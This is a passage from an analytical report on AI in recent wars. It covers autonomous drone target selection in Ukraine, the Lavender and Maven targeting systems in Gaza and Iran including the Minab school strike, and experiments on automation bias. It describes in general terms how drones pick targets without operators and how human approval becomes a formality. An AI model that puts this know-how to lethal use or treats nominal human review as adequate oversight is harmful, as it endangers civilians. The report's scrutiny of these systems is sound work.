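CSIS also found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so that one or two drones could hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a hit takes about seven attempts on average at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But they come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who want to sell drones. A strike could also count as successful if it landed within a "reasonable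 radius" of the target. A proper test would compare similar crews attacking similar targets through similar jamming, with and without autonomous navigation.

Accounts of the individual systems vary widely in reliability. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), for instance, reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, as able to work with or without a pilot.

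| System | What the software reportedly does | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Continues to the operator's target if the link fails | An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment (UNIAN) |
| LITAVR (Ukraine) | Identifies a target and steers the drone until impact | Ukraine's defence ministry (UNIAN) |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Picks a target out of a database, locks on and completes the strike | Soldiers who use it (LB.ua) |
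| Lancet (Russia) | Refines the final approach once the operator switches the feature on | A Russian operator, in an interview (Bondar) |
| Molniya, basic version (Russia) | Follows the object the operator has locked onto | Open sources, mostly Russian (Bondar) |
| V2U (Russia) | Searches for targets and selects them | Ukrainian examiners of captured drones (Bondar) |

Soldiers who fly a drone every day are more reliable sources about it than its manufacturer, although they too may want to impress the enemy or a donor. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including a plan for one large aircraft to direct up to ten small drones. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded them, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen them either. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

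### When the software also chooses the target

When the software also chooses the target, people decide only which kinds of object to attack and where to look for them. The drone flies to the area, often navigating by comparing the ground below with stored images. A neural network then marks anything in the video that resembles the objects in its training data, and the program picks one to attack. The software then steers the drone to the target, as in any other terminal guidance.

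The technical gap between drones that find their own targets and ordinary terminal guidance is small. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026, describes systems in which the computer finds and classifies a target and the operator only confirms the strike. Existing hardware and software could already work without that confirmation. An army could then hunt moving vehicles far behind the front without a satellite link. Molfar and AIN add that even an error rate of 25 per cent would hardly matter to Russia, because the drones are cheap and plentiful. That may be sound military reasoning, but at that rate, 100 out of 400 drones would hit the wrong target, and some would hit people's homes and cars.

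An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area before the software starts searching. The expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

The V2U is the Russian system with the strongest evidence of autonomous target choice. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive over an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres and has an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI software. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been involved. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

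Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. The incident predates the interception of the versions with modems, so an operator may have redirected the drones. The evidence for autonomy is therefore weaker than for the later drones.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, more advanced than the basic version, hit a wall and exploded while flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) writes that Ukrainian officers and drone experts believe people programmed the drone to fly to that station and it then chose its exact target by itself, most likely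 the propane tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the evidence for this belief. The drones that attacked the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the fatal drone's group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the fatal drone's computer was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and examine code that showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

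Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in two other drones from the city were its own, but an army could use the same computer purely for navigation. The evidence that the software chose targets comes from the code, and everyone who has publicly described the code is on the Ukrainian side. Meduza also notes that the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Even so, several independent pieces of evidence suggest that the software chose targets, and this is the best-documented case so far. Bondar told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

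Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the strike as having no human in the loop, which is true only of the last part of the flight, because people had already chosen the petrol station as the target. Unless the station was serving a military purpose, it was a civilian object, and a pilot steering the drone into the same propane tanks by hand would have been just as wrong to attack it. The three people died because the drone hit a wall, so their deaths are weak evidence of how well the software recognises propane tanks. The software seems to have taken over only the final part of the targeting, although the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, cite the strike as a sign of a slide towards fully autonomous weapons.

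Ukraine is also testing such weapons. In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without a radio link in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those strikes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an allegation, which surfaced in June 2026, that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 with no human oversight. The journal treats the allegation as unconfirmed. If it is true, the software was targeting people rather than objects, which the ICRC wants states to prohibit altogether.

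Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said around the same time that both sides were still in the early stages of combat testing AI that chooses its own targets, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* makes the stronger claim that the Geran-4, a Russian long-range drone, finds and strikes targets on its own. Molfar and AIN connect the Geran-4 with a module for visual navigation, a much more modest ability.

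### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The argument over whether a drone has already killed someone without a human choosing the target began with events in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had hunted down retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small armed quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, among the weapons involved, and said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. It didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while selecting a target autonomously, though many journalists took the report to describe the first autonomous killing. STM's chief executive later insisted that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. The published evidence indicated that the drone might be able to attack autonomously, but didn't establish which mode its users had chosen.

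Wreckage has the same limitation. If a drone has both a radio and a computer, the remains would look the same whether its operator picked the target or switched on a search mode and put down the controls. A missing antenna is more informative because it rules out a pilot during the flight, unless the explosion destroyed the antenna. But a planner may still have marked one particular building on a satellite photograph before launch. To tell that apart from a search for any building of a certain type, investigators need the software, which may be encrypted or burnt. The army that recovers the wreckage is usually at war with the army that launched the drone, so it has a motive to describe the weapon as a killer robot.

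Video is even less useful for establishing whether a drone chose its own target. Russian soldiers publish clips in which coloured boxes surround vehicles and buildings, but tportal notes that nobody has independently confirmed them. A box also shows only that software detected something, and the operator may still have chosen the target. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, released footage of a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the flight path told CSIS that it looked more like a human pilot's steering than an algorithm's. The best evidence would be the drone's log together with the control station's record of what the operator saw and pressed, but the army that carried out the strike has little reason to publish either.

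### Who decides, and under what rules

With terminal guidance, the operator decides on each strike. Designers who build a V2U without a modem take that decision away from everyone who later handles the drone, except the people who load its route and target types. A commander can refuse to launch the drone but can't call it back.

Ukraine's defence ministry has shaped what drone technology is available. DroneXL (2026) reported that under Fedorov the ministry opened millions of combat drone videos to AI developers and used a marketplace tied to a points system for verified strikes. Because such a system rewards hits, a unit that keeps losing drones to jamming has a strong reason to want terminal guidance. Fedorov's removal in July 2026 followed months of conflict with the commander-in-chief, and RUSI's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister* says important issues between the ministry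 and the General Staff remain unresolved.

Volunteers and civilian engineers first built Russia's Molniya drone in garage workshops. The government paid to expand production once the drone had proved effective at the front, and the company Sudoplatov took charge of manufacturing. Volunteers therefore made some of the design decisions before any ministry was responsible for the weapon.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published rules on when a drone may choose its own target. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, although in practice its forces left decisions to attack to humans. Zhluktenko said in 2026 that the deployed systems still kept a human in the loop to a significant extent. Commanders could drop this practice without breaking any published rule. Russia put forward a draft AI law in March 2026 that would take effect in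 September 2027, but it exempts defence and security uses.

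## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American staff used AI to help decide which people and buildings to put on a list of targets. The weapons that hit those targets didn't need any AI of their own, unlike the attack drones in Ukraine, which carry their software on board. As far as the public record shows, a person approved the strikes in both wars, but people disagree about how meaningful that approval was.

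### From raw data to a strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines how the US military picks targets, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners turn the result into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for individual units. People can do all of this without AI, but much more slowly.

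The best-documented software for speeding it up is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Drawing on CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the steps are roughly these:

1. The software brings satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024.
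2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Language models can summarise documents or look for patterns across thousands of these detections.
3. The software ranks candidates, and it also proposes aircraft or missiles for each one, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. An operator checks the label, picks a target and a weapon, and gets whatever approvals the commander requires.
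5. The operator sends the order from the same screen and watches the result.

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Maven in its early years, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had a targeting cell of about 20 people that matched the performance of a celebrated cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

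An error made in the first step can easily persist through the rest. If an old file wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the operator's map shows it as a barracks, and the entry looks just like the correct ones. To notice the error, the operator would have to go back to the original evidence or get a new photograph.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His April 2024 investigation, which Green Social Thought reposted, describes a program called Lavender. His six anonymous sources were Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets, according to another repost by Progressive Hub. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024).

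Lavender reportedly gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Someone in the military has to decide what score makes a person a target, and lowering that threshold makes the list longer without any change to the software. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other facilities. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report said it generated targets "almost automatically". The Conversation also describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list goes home. The officers said the army usually attacked these people at home at night, with their families there.

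Nordot gives the reported limits on civilian deaths, which come from the same investigation.

| Reported figure | What it measures | Who provided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 37,000 | People Lavender marked as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war | Officers, anonymously |
| About 10 per cent | Cases that the army regarded as errors | Officers, describing what the army knew |
| About 20 seconds | Time spent on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | One officer, describing personal practice |
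| 15 or 20 | Civilian deaths the army would accept to kill a low-level Hamas member | Officers, anonymously |
| Up to 100 | Civilian deaths the army would accept to kill a commander | Officers, anonymously |

The 20-second figure, probably the most quoted of these, comes from a single officer, so it can't establish an average for the whole army. It may still have been typical, since the officers also said the army didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone.

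An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000, but misidentification may not have been the main danger to civilians. If the air force bombed 100 homes because of Lavender's list, and each strike killed the person marked and three relatives, ten of the people marked would have been listed by mistake. The 300 relatives would have died even if the list were perfect. Officers set the limit on civilian deaths and chose to attack people at home, so a more accurate program would not have prevented most of this harm.

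The army could also have made each check longer. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, the checks would take about 6,170 hours, which 30 officers could complete in the same five weeks. If the 20-second figure is right, it reflects a choice about priorities more than a shortage of staff. *The Human–Machine Team*, a 2021 book whose author later turned out to head an Israeli intelligence unit, described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

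The Israeli military said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, according to the AI Incident Database. In November 2023, it had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

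Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because officers can spend 20 seconds on each name even if the army's rules require independent examination. The denial that any AI system identifies operatives is harder to reconcile with their account. Six insiders' descriptions of the same program are decent evidence that it exists and that officers relied on it heavily, but weaker evidence for the exact numbers, which only the military's own logs could confirm.

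### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

In February 2024, the US military publicly linked Maven to specific strikes for the first time. Centcom's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify targets for attacks on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The following week, the Washington Post reported that American forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven and Claude, in an article reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). An extract on OODA Loop shows that the Post cited three people familiar with the system when describing how Maven supplied and prioritised targets. According to Vision of Humanity, Centcom also reported 1,000 targets on the first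 day, and more than 13,000 by 9 April.

The figure of 1,000 counts targets struck. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of importance. Later summaries have been less precise. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), for example, describes an Anthropic chatbot helping to identify nearly 1,000 targets. The public evidence supports the claim that Maven was central to planning the opening day, but it doesn't show that AI found every target or how many involved Claude.

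Maven accessed Claude through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Palantir's other software. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Claude had powered all of Maven's language functions up to the time of CSIS's article, but the Pentagon was by then trying to replace it after a contract dispute.

Accounts of what Claude did there differ a good deal. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together but doesn't recommend targets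 itself.

Defense One is surely right that Maven could find targets without Claude, because Maven's image recognition is older than any large language model. But summarising is harder to separate from recommending than Defense One suggests. If a model condenses forty documents about a building into a paragraph that mentions a naval commander and leaves out a playground, the reader will probably approve the strike, even though the model recommended nothing.

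### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but hasn't released its findings. Officials involved in the investigation spoke to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

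The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used by targeting staff, which continued to list the site as military. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those the system recommended for the first day.

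The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. Those personnel had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't say why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that since the strike, the company has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. The function has already caught some anomalies.

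There were also fewer people to notice the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, although they weren't mandatory, and the officials weren't sure one would have caught the error.

In March, before these details emerged, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said AI would have been less likely to make the mistake. Albergotti points out that a web search would have found the school. *Military Times* quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge but also thought the attackers had simply struck the coordinates they were given.

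These accounts are fairly consistent. People misclassified the school, and an analyst's correction got stuck in the wrong system, so AI didn't cause the original error. The software then helped move the site onto a strike list, and some of the staff who should have checked the old file assumed that the software would check it. Nothing published suggests that an AI system decided on the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

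In September 2026, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and that the United States had committed a war crime by launching it. The mission concluded that American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

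The mission's report says the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it properly. If so, the school wasn't on the list only because of an old label, and somebody had also handled recent information about it. The Pentagon's own report might resolve this, but according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers were planning in October to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion.

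Much less is known about AI's part in other strikes. The UN mission reached a similar legal conclusion about an attack the same day on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, which Centcom denies carrying out. Amnesty International (2026) has called for investigations of March attacks on crowded parts of Tehran, and noted reports of civilian deaths in an American attack on a wedding in September. No published inquiry seems to have established whether Maven helped select any of these targets, and the US military's wide use of Maven is not enough to show that it did.

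### One target every 86 seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to treat this as the time somebody had to check each target. That would be true only if one person checked all of them, one after another, without a break. The average time for a check is:

time per check = (number of reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ (number of targets × checks per target)

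Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two people must check every target separately, each check gets 7.2 minutes. Centcom hasn't said how many people reviewed its targets, so the staffing levels below are only illustrations.

| Reviewers | Hours each one works | Time per target with one check | Time per check if two people check each target |
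| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds | Not possible |
| 4 | 12 | 2 min 53 s | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 14 min 24 s | 7 min 12 s |
| 20 | 24, over two days | 28 min 48 s | 14 min 24 s |
| 100 | 24, over two days | 2 h 24 min | 1 h 12 min |

The result depends heavily on staffing, especially on the number of reviewers in the scarcest role. If four lawyers must review every target, they have under three minutes for each, and adding 80 intelligence analysts doesn't change that.

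The calculation also leaves out any review of targets before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. They said reviewers would also have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Some of the 1,000 targets may therefore have had many hours of attention over several years and others very little, a difference that an average rate of strikes doesn't show.

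The later weeks of the war may be more worrying than the first day, even though the pace was slower. Centcom's figures imply about 12,000 targets over the 40 days after the opening day, or 300 a day, one every 4.8 minutes. Staff presumably identified a larger share of these targets during the fighting, so they would have had less earlier vetting to rely on.

More time doesn't guarantee a better check either. The Minab site had been in American files for years, and at least one analyst had looked closely enough to notice that it had changed. Even with half an hour, a reviewer who had only the old classification might well have approved the strike. A recent photograph of the football pitch might have been enough to prevent approval, even in an 86-second review. Reviewers need both time and evidence from outside the file they are checking.

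### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that a person who approves targets at this speed adds little. The officer who told +972 about the 20 seconds also said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and the investigation found that officers treated Lavender's output as though a human had made the decision. Defense One makes a similar argument about Iran, saying that Maven let staff move from finding a target to selecting it faster than they could check the steps in between. Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that people may come to depend too much on the machine and skip critical review. Laboratory experiments on automation bias give this concern some support.

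Defenders reply first that a person still decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. This is probably true, but it doesn't really answer the critics, because someone approved the attack on the school as well.

Their better argument is that software can make checking more thorough. A program can compare every candidate with the no-strike list, look for new walls in satellite images and search the web for a school's name, and it will check the thousandth target as thoroughly as the first. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour. Targeting also goes wrong without such tools. In August 2021, well before Maven became so central, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten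 civilians after staff misidentified the target.

The evidence for greater precision is thin so far. CSIS's most striking figures are about speed and staffing. They show that fewer people can process more targets, not that they hit fewer civilians. According to older Pentagon figures cited by *Military Times*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. By all accounts the system has improved greatly since then. But recognising a tank in a photograph is a different skill from noticing that a correctly located building has changed its purpose, which was the skill that mattered in Minab.

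Automated legal checks have the same strengths and weaknesses. Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, the Guardian reported, according to The Decoder. A draft assessment could remind a hurried lawyer to ask when the site was last photographed. But if the database wrongly lists a school as a military building and the software relies on that entry, it will produce a well-reasoned legal argument for bombing the school. A lawyer who receives a finished justification may also find it harder to start by asking whether to attack at all.

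Better software might make the law more demanding, because commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on their tools. Comparing new and old satellite images of 1,000 sites in an afternoon would have been unrealistic in 2003. If Maven can now do this in minutes, a commander who doesn't ask for it has a weaker excuse. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats the strike as a direct attack based on outdated intelligence, with an apparent failure to verify the target. That reading applies whether or not software produced the target list.

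The two sides disagree most about how armies will use the time the software saves. Staff who finish a day's work in ten minutes can spend the rest of the day checking it or preparing more targets. Before the attack on Iran, Centcom used Maven to cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, so the time saved went mostly to preparing more targets. American forces had in recent years used several intelligence sources and specialist advisers on the civilian environment before approving a strike, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted after Minab, and the software didn't require them to stop.

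Armed forces could settle much of this argument by publishing how often reviewers rejected a proposed target, how long they spent on each one, and how many approved targets later proved wrong. A rejection rate near zero would suggest that approval had become a formality, unless the error rate among approved targets was also near zero. Neither Israel nor the United States has released such figures for these wars.

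### Why rules on autonomous weapons don't reach these systems

Diplomats and the Pentagon both define autonomous weapons as ones that select their own targets. The Tomahawks at Minab don't fit this definition, because people had chosen the building they flew to. Lavender doesn't fit it either, because it produces a list of names and doesn't fire anything.

The definition depends on whether a person selects the target, regardless of how carefully they do so. A 20-second look at a name is therefore enough to keep a system outside the rules. A drone that flies to one petrol station and picks out a propane tank by itself falls under them, although it threatens far fewer people than a list of 37,000 names. The rules also give armies an incentive to keep a nominal approval step, since removing it would trigger extra testing and review.

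There are reasonable arguments for keeping the definition narrow. Decision-support software includes maps, spreadsheets and translation programs, and a treaty that covered all of them would be nearly impossible to enforce. A person asked to approve a strike can refuse, but nobody can do so once a drone has lost its radio link and is selecting targets without human input. IHL applies to the people who approve a strike whatever tools they use, so the UN mission could reach its conclusion about Minab without deciding what part AI had played.

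But IHL mostly operates after the fact, and it doesn't specify how a commander should test a targeting system or how many reviewers to employ. Some officials have tried to set rules in advance. A draft text at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. American and Russian diplomats had that provision removed in September 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited by IANS. The provision might have been useful, but the draft as reported didn't specify how thorough the review had to be, so the officer with the 20-second check could have complied with it.

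The House defence bill goes further. It would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack, as Brian Hudson explains in Foreign Policy in Focus. These systems clearly include Maven. Hudson objects that the bill wouldn't automatically suspend a system after a disaster or guarantee the public an explanation. The Pentagon would still write the policy, so it could decide how much checking a recommended target needs.

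## Experiments on how well people check a machine's advice

People who check a machine's advice can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the failure to check enough, and it includes errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person checking it.

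Trusting a machine too much or too little can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and its users relied, as usual, on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Telling officers to trust software less would therefore reduce some errors and increase others.

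### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomised the type of adviser, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

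Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident that they understand the technology. But about half the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was often an improvement. These rates show how much people relied on the advice, which isn't quite the same as how biased they were.

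In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

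When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in a first experiment with 135 people, and in 67 per cent in a second with 423 people online. Across all these disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Accuracy could fall below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because reversing an answer helped only when the first answer had been wrong. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Giving the robot a human appearance and manner made little difference.

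The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, since Horowitz and Kahn's 23 per cent includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Participants in the drone study also had only a fading memory of the evidence to rely on, and they got no feedback that would have shown them the robot's advice was useless. Those who switched to the robot's answer had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't. Deferring to a second opinion is fairly reasonable when you are close to guessing. The experiment is good evidence that unsure people will follow an untested machine, but weaker evidence about how an analyst would act who can look at the photograph again.

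### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages are out of all the rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. The difference is clear, though it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

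Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in about 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. These figures probably overstate participants' distrust considerably. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the comparison includes nearly that many, 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer isn't a rejection. The researchers say that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

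The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study can't establish that because the groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also less inclined than civilians to believe that AI is more accurate than humans, though more of them thought it had many benefits.

The largest experimental study with military personnel points towards too little trust in AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the software's reasoning reduced this aversion.

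This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli officers who described 20-second approvals in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts are probably wrong. But people may take more care when they know researchers are watching than they would during a night shift in a war. Reluctance to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may also be good judgement, whoever or whatever recommended it.

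Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice on a question that has no correct answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the assistant advised minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human, so the robot seems to have been about as persuasive as a person. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 changed again. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because they were asked again.

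In other settings the machine made no measurable difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, ran simulated battles in Australia in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* similarly warns researchers not to assume that people always consider the software's data.

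These results suggest that people defer most to the software when they can't easily see the answer themselves. That is worrying for targeting, because staff use it mainly for material that is too plentiful or too obscure to examine by eye.

### Advice from a chatbot

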